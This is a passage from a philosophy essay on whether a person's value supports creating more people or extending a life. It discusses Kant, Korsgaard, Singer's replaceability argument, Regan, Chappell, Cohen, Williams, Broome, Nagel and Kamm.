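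The novelist Ayn Rand similarly argued that something is valuable because it makes value possible. She claimed that only living things can act to gain or keep anything, so values are impossible without life, and each living thing's own life is therefore its ultimate value. Robert Nozick objected in 1971 that even if only living beings can have values, it doesn't follow that life is itself a value, let alone the ultimate one. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, accuses Rand of confusing what someone values with what is good. He also asks what she means by calling each individual an end in himself. If Smith's life is an end only for Smith, she has given Jones no reason not to sacrifice it. If it is an end absolutely, Jones would seem to have reason to promote Smith's life as well as his own, which Rand denies. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, accepts that life makes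 values possible, but points out that a hedonist can treasure life because every pleasure depends on it and still hold that pleasure is the ultimate value. Moen thinks happiness is the ultimate purpose of valuing, although life is the proper standard for deciding what to do.

### An end that already exists

Most ends are things that someone wants to bring about, such as a finished house. At 4:437 Kant says that a rational being is instead an end that already exists, and that we must think of such an end negatively, as something we must never act against.

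Kant argues from the good will, which he thinks is good without qualification, whatever it achieves. If the end of a good will had to be something it produces, its goodness would depend on that result. So there must be an end that it can honour without producing anything.

For example, when a man bakes a birthday cake for his sister, the cake is an end he wants to produce, while his sister is an end in the sense that he is baking it for her sake. He has a reason to make the cake because there isn't one yet, but he has no similar reason to bring a sister into existence.

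This is why Kant's principle supports respecting people but not creating more of them. If I lie to Ana to get her money, I act against someone who exists, but if I decide not to have a child, I haven't used or ignored anyone. The principle also limits what anyone may do to increase the number of people. A government that forced Ana to have three children would be using her merely as a means, and it couldn't defend itself by saying that there were now four ends in themselves instead of one.

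Kant asks for more than restraint. At 4:430 he says we should develop our talents and help other people achieve their ends, and he distinguishes preserving humanity as an end from furthering it. In his examples, furthering humanity means doing more for people who exist, as a woman does when she practises the piano or helps a neighbour find work. These examples don't support a defender of the quantity step who appeals to the word "furthering".

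In *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), David Cummiskey argued that Kant's reasons for valuing rational beings support promoting that value, even by sacrificing some people to save more. Most Kantians reject this. If he is right, there may be reason to save five people rather than one, but all six already exist. To show that we should create another person, we would need the further premise that a new rational being makes the world better.

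Kant's phrase "the existence of which in itself has an absolute worth" sounds like line 3, but it fits 4:437 better to read him as ascribing what Bradley calls Kantian value, which calls for respect. Kant says there that rational beings aren't ends to be produced, which would be strange if he meant that the world is better for containing them. A follower of Kant can still believe that the world would be better with more people in it, but needs another argument for this.

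The same is true if "more of me" means a longer life. A doctor who respects Ana won't let her die to save himself trouble. But a longer life doesn't make her more of an end in itself, so the extra years must get their value from something else, as in Bradley's example of Jane.

### Could two people be worth more than one?

To add people up, we would need some way of comparing what they are worth. Kant says that persons have a dignity infinitely far above any price, which nobody can compare with a price without violating it. David Velleman takes this kind of comparison to be inappropriate, because to appreciate a person properly is to consider that person alone. Walden makes the stronger claim that it is impossible. He begins with an argument that persons have infinite value, which treats the value of anything as a cardinal number, the kind of number that gives the size of a set:

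1. No possible thing is worth more than any person. By "things" Walden means whatever has value only because of its relation to persons, such as a muffin.
2. For every finite number, there could be a thing whose value is greater than that number.
3. Suppose a person's value were finite. By the second premise, there could be a thing worth more than that person, which contradicts the first.
4. So the value of a person is infinite.

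Walden supports the first premise by saying that a muffin can't be worth more than the pleasure and nourishment that make it valuable, and that the value of all such things ultimately depends on persons. He supports the second by imagining Veronica, the only person in her world, who raises the value she puts on tea by a quarter every time she wonders whether tea is really valuable. If she wonders faster and faster, there is no limit to how much she will value it.

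The smallest infinite cardinal is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀. If each person were worth ℵ₀, two people would be worth as much as one, so another person like me would add nothing to the total.

But this still compares two people with one. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, showed that some infinite sets are larger than others, so infinite value alone doesn't make comparison impossible. Walden therefore imagines people who play a game in which every answer is a set, and who value larger sets more, with no upper limit even among the infinite ones. For any cardinal, finite or infinite, there could then be a thing worth more. Since no thing can be worth more than a person, no cardinal is large enough to measure a person's value. Walden concludes that this value can't be increased or reduced, in the sense Cantor meant when he said the same of the "absolutely infinite".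 If so, it is meaningless to say that two people are worth more than one.

Walden's point about the muffin shows at most that a thing is worth no more than all the people its value depends on put together. So a vaccine that a million people need could still be worth more than any one of them. Veronica's case avoids that problem because she is alone, but we might doubt that tea becomes more valuable whenever she decides to value it more. Assuming that it does would be another version of the standpoint step.

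If Walden is right, we also cannot claim that rescuing five people is better than rescuing one on the grounds that five people are worth more. He admits that much of ethical theory would be groundless if it depended on such comparisons, though he thinks it is hard to tell which parts do. A rescuer might have other reasons to save the five, such as each person's claim to help.

### Good for whom?

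In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), her book on our obligations to animals, Korsgaard gives a different reason to reject the quantity step. She regards all goodness as "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone (Korsgaard 2022, *Précis of Fellow Creatures*). She concludes that we can't add up goods that belong to different creatures. If a concert gives Ana and Ben an hour of pleasure each, it is good for each of them, but nobody gets two hours' worth of good from it.

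Korsgaard therefore doubts that a world full of happy creatures is better than an empty one. The happy creatures' lives are good for them, but the empty world contains nobody who is worse off for lacking such a life. This is also part of her disagreement with utilitarians, who she thinks treat creatures as places where value occurs.

Her view gives much more support to the wish for a longer life. She holds that a creature's good consists in functioning well, and that functioning well is essentially the same thing as its life. Twenty more healthy years would therefore be good for Ana.

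*Fellow Creatures* applies the same reasoning to creating animals. Some utilitarians think we ought to eliminate predation if we ever learn how. Since predators keep down the numbers of their prey, we would then have to control how wild animals breed, and in effect decide which species exist. Korsgaard calls this "creation ethics". She replies, tentatively, that we can't do animals any good by extensively changing their natures. If people replaced tigers with a gentler species, no tiger would be better off, because different animals would exist in their place. She compares this to gentrification, in which one community has to leave so that a more convenient one can move in.

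A reviewer of *Fellow Creatures* in the journal *Philosophy* compares our world with one whose only inhabitant is a blobfish. Korsgaard has to say that our world is better for the creatures in it, that the other is better for the blobfish, and that neither is better than the other. The reviewer finds this implausible, since our world has more individuals, more species, more diversity and human beings. Korsgaard doesn't regard this as an objection, and she says in the book that if two scenarios contain entirely different creatures, neither can be better.

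The blobfish example may be too easy a test of her view, because someone who shares it can say that we prefer our world only because we live in it. A harder test would be two worlds with no creatures in common, one where everybody is in agony and one where everybody flourishes. By her principle, neither world is better. She could still say that the agony is terrible for those who suffer it, and that this is reason enough not to create them. But many people will feel that they can also rank the two worlds, and for them this will count against her view.

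If everything good is good for someone, it may seem hard to explain why Ana's good should matter to Ben. Korsgaard answers with a new version of the regress argument. When we act, we take what is good for us to be good absolutely. By this she means that it is good from everyone's point of view, as part of a shared good we can all pursue together, not that it is good apart from any point of view. In treating our own good this way, we regard ourselves as ends in ourselves, and we must then regard others the same way.

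Korsgaard argues that this covers animals too. Many of the things we take to be good, such as avoiding pain, are good for us as animals and not just as rational beings. So the self we treat as an end is the self for whom things can be good or bad, and a hen has such a self too. Some critics object that we might value our animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard asks them to imagine they are about to lose their reason but can decide beforehand whether anyone will torture them afterwards. She thinks nobody could sincerely say the torture shouldn't matter. She also says nothing in the argument gives us reason to value our animal nature only in that way.

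Kahn isn't convinced. When he asks his students whether they should fear being tortured after someone has wiped their brains clean, most say no. He adds that many people care what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves. Similarly, someone might dread her own future pain because it will be hers, without committing herself to any view about hens.

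Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, finds a problem earlier in the argument. He says that "good absolutely" has two senses. When Ana asks for the treatment, she may well think that anyone could understand her request, because anyone in her situation would have reason to do the same. In that sense, everyone can recognise that the treatment is good. But it doesn't follow that her getting it is part of a shared good that everyone has reason to pursue. Ben can understand why she wants the treatment and still have no reason to help her get it.

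Korsgaard says that our right to confer absolute value on our ends is limited by everyone else's right to do the same, so we must act on principles that any rational being could accept. Godfrey-Smith replies by imagining two people who each want the other's poorly guarded possessions. Each can accept the other's principle in the sense of seeing that the other is acting sensibly, but this doesn't yet give either of them a reason to leave the other's things alone.

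*The Sources of Normativity* gives a more ambitious answer. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public in the way meanings are. If you are hurting someone and he shouts at you to stop, she says, you can't hear his words as mere noise, and hearing them as words means acknowledging that he has given you a reason. This may well describe how most of us respond, but a sceptic can say that he understands the words and the other man's reason for shouting them, and deny that this makes the reason his own.

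*Reassessing the Foundation of Korsgaard's Approach to Ethics* also quotes Korsgaard's argument against giving one's own needs special weight. If Ana put her needs first just because they were hers, she would be acting as if that gave them extra force. According to Korsgaard, their force comes from her humanity, and Ben has that too. This argument works against someone who already agrees that in valuing herself she values her humanity. Godfrey-Smith doubts that our ordinary choices involve anything like this. Ana may want the treatment because she wants to see her garden next spring, without having any view about rational nature.

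## Replacing one happy animal with another: are individuals valuable, or their experiences?

Kant and Korsgaard think that what happens to someone matters because that individual matters. Classical utilitarians think that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and that individuals matter because they feel them. Both sides can agree that a farmer should keep his hens comfortable, but they find it harder to agree about whether he may kill a happy hen and replace her with another.

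Suppose a farmer has room for only one hen, and she has three good years ahead of her. He kills her painlessly in her sleep and hatches a chick that will have three equally good years. If he had let the hen live, he would never have hatched the chick. Replaceability is the claim that the world has lost nothing of value in a case like this.

The case tests the bearer step because we have to say what was valuable. If the hen herself was valuable, her death looks like a loss, however much the chick enjoys its life. If only her experiences were valuable, the chick's experiences can make up for the ones she loses. But then we can't use the hen's own value to argue that it was good for the world to have her in it.

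### Singer and the demand for bacon

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating pork by saying that pigs have a strong interest in the demand for bacon, since without it there wouldn't be any pigs. Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of his *Practical Ethics*, and notes that the food writer Michael Pollan has revived it.

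Whether a utilitarian should accept the argument depends on whose happiness counts. On what Singer calls the total view, we should produce as much happiness as possible, including by creating new beings. On the prior existence view, we should consider only beings that already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The chick will exist only if the farmer kills the hen, so its happiness can make up for her death on the total view but not on the prior existence view.

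Singer says that anyone who holds the total view must regard sentient beings as valuable only because they make valuable experiences possible. On this view, sentient beings are like receptacles, and breaking one doesn't matter as long as its contents are transferred to another without spilling. He warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure can't exist outside a conscious being the way a liquid can exist outside a jar.

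Singer also thinks that people who use the argument to defend eating meat should be uncomfortable with its implications. It can't justify factory farming, which gives animals lives that seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. If creating happy lives is good, we should perhaps replace most human beings with a much larger number of happy mice. Someone who thinks that happy people are better than happy mice should then want as many happy people as possible. That favors growing plants over raising animals, because most land can feed more people that way. The argument also applies to humans at a mental level similar to that of the animals. Singer imagines parents who have a clone made of each child. The clone lives happily, but its mind never develops beyond infancy, and the parents later have it killed for its organs. Defenders of this practice could say that it benefits the clones,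 because they would never have existed without the demand for organs.

Even so, Singer doesn't think we can simply adopt the prior existence view. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit about two women. One is pregnant and could take a harmless pill to cure a defect in the fetus. The other is not yet pregnant and could avoid having a child with the same defect by waiting three months to conceive, but she would then have a different child. If the first doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait, they seem to have acted equally wrongly. But the second woman hasn't made her child worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Singer thinks that to explain what she did wrong, we have to give weight to the life of the child she could have had, which brings us closer to the view that individuals are replaceable.

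McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, replies that the example supports less than Singer supposes. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, whereas the farmer must choose between letting a hen live and adding a new one. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each choice gives somebody sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each.

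### Which beings does Singer count as replaceable?

In all three editions of *Practical Ethics*, Singer was a preference utilitarian, judging actions by how far they satisfied or frustrated preferences. He thought self-aware beings, who see themselves as existing over time and can want to go on living, are not replaceable. He considered beings that are conscious but not self-aware replaceable, because killing them painlessly doesn't frustrate any preference about the future.

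He supports this by comparing death with sleep. If an animal has no expectations when it falls asleep and no sense of having existed before when it wakes, then from its own point of view nothing links its experiences before and after sleep. Killing it and creating another would make no more difference to its awareness than letting it sleep and wake. But if Ana falls asleep hoping to finish her degree, replacing her with a new person who also enjoys studying wouldn't fulfil that hope.

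Singer admits it is hard to know which animals lack self-awareness. A commentator on his chapter doubts that the distinction between self-aware animals and others matters as much as he thinks. A cow walking toward greener grass wants something she can get only if she is still alive a few minutes later. Killing her on the way frustrates that desire, even if she has no concept of life or death.

Singer's reasons for protecting persons changed. In the first edition (1979), he suggested applying the total view to beings that aren't self-conscious and the prior existence view to those that are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) recounts that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition. By then he also had to answer an objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had reviewed the first edition. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live,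 Hart asked, why can't new preferences created to replace that desire outweigh it too?

Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not in itself good. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make people thirsty so that we can give them water. He proposed treating each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, so that satisfying the preference merely cancels the debit. Suppose someone kills Ana, who has a hundred unsatisfied preferences about her future. The killer then creates Cara, who will satisfy all hundred of her own preferences. Cara's debits will be cancelled, but Ana's hundred will remain.

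Nobody satisfies every preference. If Cara satisfies ninety-eight, she leaves two debits, and it would have been better for her never to have existed. The same would be true of all of us. Singer compared a universe without any sentient life with one full of people who have love, friendship, knowledge and great art, though not everything they want. It seemed obvious to him that the second was better, and that a universe of happy sheep would also be better than the empty one. So in the 2011 edition he added a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, to avoid the conclusion that we would all be better off never having existed.

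McMahan thinks this addition brings the original problem back. If the happiness in a life can outweigh its frustrated preferences, then it can be permissible to have children, but enough happiness in new lives could also outweigh Ana's desire to go on living. If no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated preference, then happiness in new lives can't outweigh Ana's desire, but nobody may have a child, because every child will want some things that it never gets.

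Singer later became a hedonistic utilitarian. *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which he wrote with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, discusses replaceability only briefly, and McMahan finds the discussion inconclusive. In a recent edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer says he is still unsure whether it is good to create beings who will have happy lives, and whether this can justify killing them. McMahan doesn't think the change to hedonism should make any difference. Replaceability depends on whether a utilitarian counts the good of creating someone, and both hedonists and preference utilitarians can either count it or not.

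McMahan himself defends a more limited kind of replaceability. He thinks the strength of an individual's interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit would be and how closely the individual is now psychologically connected to their future self who would receive it. Ana has memories and plans that connect her to herself in ten years. A creature that isn't self-conscious has very little connecting it to its own future, so it has only a weak interest in going on living. There is still a reason not to kill it, partly for its own sake, but the reason to create a creature with a better life can outweigh that reason.

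Even Ana's much stronger interest might be outweighed if killing her allowed an enormous number of happy people to exist. McMahan therefore rejects utilitarianism and accepts constraints against killing people even when killing them would have better results.

### Regan's cup

Tom Regan, who defended animal rights against Singer's utilitarian approach, thought the mistake came earlier in the argument. His essay *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985), which outlines his 1983 book of the same name, describes a cup that sometimes contains sweet liquid and sometimes bitter. Only the liquid has value. According to Regan, utilitarians think of people and animals as cups, valuing our feelings of satisfaction but not us.

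Regan argues that because utilitarians value experiences rather than the individuals who have them, they can't explain what is wrong with killing his Aunt Bea, a rich and cranky old woman who wants to go on living. If he killed her secretly and gave much of her money to a children's hospital, the joy of the patients' families might outweigh the loss of her not very cheerful remaining years. A utilitarian who adds up satisfactions would then have to approve of the killing.

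Singer would say that Aunt Bea is more than a receptacle because she prefers to live. But Regan agreed with Hart that this only turns her from a receptacle of pleasure into a receptacle of preferences (Allegri 2019, *Respect, Inherent Value, Subjects-of-a-Life*). Under this view, somebody else's equally strong preference for killing her would balance hers.

Regan instead holds that individuals have what he calls inherent value. He reserves "intrinsic value" for experiences such as pleasure, although inherent value is also value that something has in itself. We can't work out an individual's inherent value by adding up how good its experiences are. Individuals also can't earn more of it or lose it through what they do, so a criminal has as much as a saint.

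Being the subject of a life is enough to give an individual this value. Such individuals have beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of their own future. They can act to get what they want, and their lives go well or badly for them whether or not anyone else has a use for them. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan applied the description to mentally normal mammals at least a year old, to avoid endless arguments about where to draw the line. In the preface to the 2004 edition, he says there is abundant reason to think that birds are subjects of a life too. If they are, the farmer has killed an individual with the same inherent value as he has.

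In the preface, Regan also answers R. G. Frey, a utilitarian who objected that some human lives are much worse than others and so can't be equally valuable. Regan agrees that some lives are worse, but says inherent value belongs to the individual, not to that individual's life. On his view, a patient with severe dementia may have little to enjoy and still have the same inherent value as her doctor.

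This distinction makes the bearer step much harder to justify. Regan would agree with Ana that she has value, but he doesn't infer that the world is better because she exists. Under his principle of respect, her value means that others mustn't treat her as a mere means to the best total result. Like Kant's Formula of Humanity, this principle gives nobody a reason to create another subject. Living twenty more years wouldn't increase Ana's value either, since inherent value doesn't come in degrees.

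A defender of the quantity step could point out that equal values can still add up. Two voters with equal votes have two votes between them, and two hens could likewise have twice as much inherent value as one. Regan's claim that all subjects have this value equally doesn't rule this out. His principle of respect is a stronger objection to the step, because it governs how we treat those who have inherent value and doesn't require us to increase their number. He wanted to abolish commercial animal farming. This would leave far fewer pigs and hens, which he didn't regard as a reason to keep it.

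Regan also allows that pleasures are valuable, so he could accept that an extra happy hen would add something good to the world. But that would be because her pleasures were good, which he could say without believing in inherent value.

The hedonistic view that Regan rejects makes it easier to reach a conclusion that sounds like line 4. If good experiences are what make the world better, twenty more happy years of Ana's life would add value, and so would a new person with similar experiences. But Ana can't use line 2 to reach this conclusion, because on this view only the happiness in those years has value, not Ana herself. A hedonist would even have to prefer Singer's universe of happy sheep to a universe of people like Ana if the sheep's universe contained a greater balance of pleasure over pain.

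Regan admits that a theory without inherent value would be simpler. He thinks we need inherent value to explain our considered moral beliefs, but someone who doesn't share his belief about the hen will feel less need for it. Warren accepts that some animals have rights, but in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory* (1987) she finds Regan's case for such strong rights unpersuasive. Allegri is more sympathetic and tries to improve the theory by introducing differences of degree.

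### Does a utilitarian have to see us as containers?

Korsgaard made a complaint very like Regan's in an interview with Erich, a LessWrong contributor. She said for utilitarians, people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen", which is why the boundaries between them don't matter. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does, a utilitarian has a reason to take it from her and give it to him. Korsgaard thinks this would be better for Jack and worse for Jill, but not better overall.

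In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell defends utilitarianism by distinguishing two versions of this complaint. Suppose a utilitarian sees that Bob is in agony and helps him only because there is some agony she can remove. Chappell agrees that this attitude is perverse, because she cares about experiences and not about the people who have them. But she could think that pain is bad because it is bad for whoever feels it. Suppose she then came to hold the strange belief that a certain pain was good for Bob. If she cared about him, she would no longer see a reason to remove it for its own sake, whereas she would still want to remove it if she cared only about reducing pain.

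This still leaves the complaint that a utilitarian treats people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines that Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two people who have swallowed poison, and that saving either would produce the same total welfare. He thinks Connie makes a deep moral mistake if she feels completely indifferent, as she might when choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She wants only the greatest total welfare and sees each person as just a way to get it.

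He thinks she should feel ambivalent instead. If she wants each person to live, for that person's own sake, and wants both equally, she will feel torn and will regret whichever death she can't prevent. She may still toss a coin, as an indifferent person might. But she will have something to regret afterwards, unlike when she chooses between the banknotes, because she will have failed to get something she wanted for its own sake.

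Connie can feel this way and still be a utilitarian, if she thinks that each person's welfare is a separate ultimate value. Chappell calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism. The values may all be of one type, but there is one for each person. When she benefits one person by doing a smaller harm to another, the benefit outweighs the harm but doesn't cancel it. In a later post, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell says that we should ideally have a distinct desire for each person's well-being.

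In *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Chappell quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the view Chappell attacks is a straw man. Total welfare is just the welfare of individuals added up, so it is hard to see how anyone could value the total for its own sake and the parts only as means. An example in *Value Receptacles* suggests an answer. If I am equally happy to have my left or right foot massaged, I seem to want some pleasure from either foot, rather than to value left-foot pleasure and right-foot pleasure as separate ends. So I can value a total without valuing each part separately, even though the total consists entirely of its parts.

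Chappell's answer to Korsgaard partly succeeds, since a utilitarian can care about Jack and Jill as separate individuals. But the utilitarian would still take Jill's car, though with regret, and Korsgaard also objects to adding up gains and losses across individuals.

The answer also doesn't rule out replacement. In *equal vs identical value* (2009), Chappell remarks that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles. He suggests that a utilitarian who wants to avoid replacing Ana with someone slightly happier can add that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects. This may not help the hen, who has few projects. Chappell doesn't extend the separate values to her either, since he says in the same post that he thinks of chickens as mere instruments to the total welfare of animals. A farmer who agreed with him about chickens could be indifferent between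 the hen and the chick.

On Chappell's view, Ana can accept a version of line 2, that her welfare matters separately from everyone else's. This supports helping her, but it doesn't support creating another person without a further premise. Chappell says that before that person exists, there is nobody in particular for whose sake we could want them to exist. We may still want them to exist for the sake of the world, but then our reason isn't Ana's value.

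### A hen, or the fact that a hen exists?

These disagreements are partly about which kinds of thing can have intrinsic value. Roderick Chisholm thought that only states of affairs can. Michael Zimmerman has defended the similar view that only particular states of things can, such as Ana's being pleased. Both can treat "this hen is valuable" as short for "some state involving this hen is valuable."

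This view is attractive because we often have to compare outcomes. When the farmer asks whether it would be better to keep the hen, he compares two ways things might be, and it would be convenient if all value belonged to such outcomes. We also naturally ask what is good about the hen. If the answer is that she enjoys scratching in the dirt, then her enjoyment seems to be a valuable state.

On this view, the bearer step is either empty or mistaken. If "I am valuable" is short for "it is valuable that I exist", line 2 means the same as line 3, and anyone who doubted line 3 should have doubted line 2. If it is short for "it is valuable that I am happy", line 3 doesn't follow, because I could exist without being happy. So Ana can't defend line 3 by first establishing that she is valuable.

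Elizabeth Anderson, by contrast, puts caring about individuals before caring about facts, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen defend a related position in "A Distinction in Value". In one of their examples, someone values one of Princess Diana's dresses for its own sake because she wore it. If it is also good that the dress exists, they think this is because the dress is valuable, so the value of its existence can't explain the value of the dress.

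Like Anderson, they point out that we cherish or admire things and people, not facts about them. Someone who thinks that states of affairs are what have value could reply that the farmer looks after his hen because he wants certain facts to hold, such as that she is warm and has enough to eat. But if we ask why he wants them to hold, he may simply say that he cares about her.

If Anderson and her allies are right, line 2 can help explain line 3, which it can't do on Chisholm's view. But line 2 doesn't establish line 3 on its own. A daughter who loves her dying father may think, because she values him, that it would be bad if he went on living in agony. To get from a person's value to the value of her existence, we need to know whether the right response to her value includes wanting her to exist.

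### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen gave a reason not to replace valuable things, and it doesn't depend on rights. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. He distinguishes valuing a particular thing from valuing it only for the amount of value it carries. A college that would give up its old library for any slightly more beautiful building cares about beauty but hardly about the library.

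Cohen was a socialist who wanted to conserve only what is valuable, so he wasn't defending existing injustice. He also thought the bias can be outweighed, so it may be right to give up what we have if the replacement would be very much better.

Applied to the hen, Cohen's view gives the farmer a reason to keep her even if the chick would have four good years instead of three. A utilitarian may complain that this favours her only because she existed first. If the chick had hatched first, the farmer would have had the same reason to keep it. Cohen can accept this, because he thinks that valuing a thing properly includes not discarding it whenever something better comes along. He doesn't claim that existing things are better than their possible replacements. This won't persuade a hedonist, who thinks that only the hen's experiences are valuable, so his view gives the farmer a reason to keep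 the hen only if we already accept something like line 2 for her.

If we accept it, his view supports a limited version of the bearer step: if the hen is valuable, there is reason to want her to go on existing. This may help Ana explain why her friends shouldn't be content to see a slightly happier person take her place, but it doesn't help her show that it would be good to create the other person too. If the farmer finds room for a second hen and hatches the chick, he will have two valuable birds to look after, but until it hatches there is no chick for him to keep.

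## Choosing whether to go on living

Cohen's bias in favour of what already exists may give Ana's friends a reason to want her to stay alive, but it doesn't explain what she would gain from the treatment that offers her twenty more good years. Here "more of me" means more time for the same person, and line 4 is easiest to believe on this reading. Nearly everyone agrees that a longer life can be good, but philosophers disagree about what makes it good, and most of their answers don't mention the value of the person living it.

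### Epicurus, Williams and reasons to stay alive

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us. The teaching notes *Is immortality desirable?* quote his Roman follower Lucretius, who defended this by arguing that grief and pain can harm a man only if he exists when they arrive. Once he is dead he doesn't exist, so nothing can go badly for him, and it makes no difference to him whether he was ever born.

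This shows at most that there is nothing unpleasant about being dead. Ana could agree and still want the treatment because of the pleasures she would otherwise miss. John Broome describes the Epicureans' answer to this too, in his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994). They thought that pleasure is the only good and is good to have while you are alive, but gives you no reason to stay alive.

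Bernard Williams replied to them in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He agreed that some desires, which he called conditional, give us no reason to go on living. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothing if one lives into one's nineties, which gives nobody a reason to reach ninety. A *categorical desire* doesn't assume that one will be alive. A woman who wants to finish her novel and see her children grow up must stay alive to do either, so she has a reason to avoid death, whatever she thinks about her own value.

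People can lose their categorical desires. Williams took his title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at age forty-two. After three hundred years she is bored with everything, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams thought something similar would eventually happen to anyone with a recognisably human character. We may doubt that, since some people enjoy the same walk every morning for decades. But if Elina was valuable at forty-two, she was presumably just as valuable three centuries later, even though, on Williams's account, she had lost her reason to go on because she had lost her desires.

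Chappell raises a problem for anyone who counts only the desires people already have. A depressed teenager might lose all his desires for a while. On their view, he would then have no reason to go on living, even if he would soon recover and flourish. Williams could answer that the teenager still has his desires, as he does when he is asleep. But suppose the depression had removed them. Most of us would still want him to live, for his own sake, because of the good things ahead of him.

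### Goods that assume one will be alive

Broome extends Williams's idea from desires to goods. A conditional good is good to have if you go on living, but it gives you no reason to do so. To explain this, he distinguishes a weak sense of "conditional" from a strong one.

Suppose I might cross the English Channel next week. If I cross, I want the sea to be smooth, and if I stay at home, I don't care how rough it is. My desire is conditional, in the weak sense, on my crossing, but it can still affect whether I should cross. Since I prefer a smooth crossing to a rough one, the two can't both be exactly as good as staying at home. If a rough crossing would be just as good as staying at home, a smooth one must be better, and a forecast of calm weather gives me a reason to go.

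Williams needs the strong sense of a conditional desire, in which having the desire leaves me indifferent about whether the condition holds. Suppose I want a warm autumn if I am alive to see it, and I think that living through a cold autumn would be no better or worse than dying before it. If my desire is conditional only in the weak sense, it follows that I would rather live through a warm autumn than die. Most people have plenty of desires like that, so if Williams had meant the weak sense, he wouldn't have needed categorical desires to answer the Epicureans.

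The strong sense seems to describe a possible state of mind. A very old woman might say that she doesn't mind whether she lives another year, but that if she does, she would like to be healthy. Her attitude is harder to express as a ranking. If a healthy year and a sick year are each exactly as good as death, they should be equally good, yet she prefers the healthy one. Broome eventually rejects conditional goods because they lead to contradictions, which become more serious when the choice is about how many children to have.

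Before rejecting the idea, he offers the "barefaced speculation" that the only kind of good that gives us a reason to stay alive may be continuing or completing tasks we have already begun. The paper he is writing gives him a reason to live until he finishes it. He may also have a reason to live long enough to write the next one, but only because it would further a career he has already started. On this suggestion, overlapping tasks give us reasons to live throughout our lives, and along the way we enjoy pleasures that wouldn't have been worth staying alive for.

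This fits a scientist in the middle of an experiment better than a retired man who has done everything he set out to do but still looks forward to breakfast. It also gives little support to line 4. If it only matters that somebody finishes the paper, Broome has no reason to stay alive once a colleague offers to finish it equally well. If it matters that he finishes it himself, he has a reason to live only until it is done.

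There is a better case for thinking that some goods are conditional. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li defends something like Singer's claim that creating a desire and then satisfying it isn't good in itself. Li imagines Mary, who could try a drug that would make her want more of it every morning. If her dealer could supply it free for ever, she would satisfy all these new desires, but this gives her no reason to try it. If he couldn't supply it, she would have a reason not to try it. Li thinks she would have this reason even if her unsatisfied desire didn't feel unpleasant.

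If we applied this view to staying alive, someone with no desires about the future could only lose by going on living, just as new people could only leave debits in Singer's ledger. We can avoid this conclusion by denying that all our reasons come from desires. Li allows that things such as knowledge and beauty may be worth wanting even for someone who doesn't want them yet.

### What makes the extra years worth having?

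If Ana has a reason to live even when she has no task to finish, we can explain what makes her future valuable in at least three ways.

- **Its contents.** Her future is valuable because of the pleasures, friendships and achievements in it, minus whatever is bad.
- **Experience itself.** Being conscious is good, apart from how pleasant or unpleasant it is.
- **Existing as such.** It is good for her still to exist, whatever she experiences and even if she experiences nothing.

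Thomas Nagel defends the second explanation in "Death" (1970). He says that experience itself has positive value, apart from whatever makes it better or worse, so a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. For example, if the good and bad things in a year add up to −3 and experience itself adds 5, the year is worth 2.

Nagel also explains how death can be a misfortune even though the dead don't suffer. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. The man doesn't mind, but he has lost the life he would have had. Death would likewise deprive Ana of the years she would have had, and Lucretius overlooks this loss by considering only pain.

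But Nagel doesn't think bare survival is worth anything. He expects almost everyone to be indifferent between dying immediately and spending the next twenty years in a coma, then dying without waking.

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm describes the Limbo Man, who has a fixed amount of good life left. He could have it now and then die, or go into a coma first and have exactly the same good life later. He prefers the coma because it puts off the time when everything will be over for him. Neither the contents of his life nor his experience of it can explain this preference. Kamm thinks people mind death partly because everything will be over for them, and also because they lose the good things that more life would bring.

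The table shows what each explanation implies about three ways of existing for another twenty years. In the first, the good and bad things in those years cancel out.

| What is valuable | Twenty conscious years with contents worth 0 | A twenty-year coma, then death | A twenty-year coma, then the same good life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Experience itself | Gain | No gain | No gain |
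| Existing as such | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Only the third explanation gives Limbo Man a reason for his preference. But if existing were valuable in itself, he should also see something good in the coma Nagel describes, from which the patient never wakes. If he doesn't, perhaps he only wants to have good years ahead of him.

His preference also leads to an odd result. Suppose he wakes for a moment every hundred years and can choose another hundred years of coma. If it is always better to put off being over, he will choose the coma every time and never have his good life.

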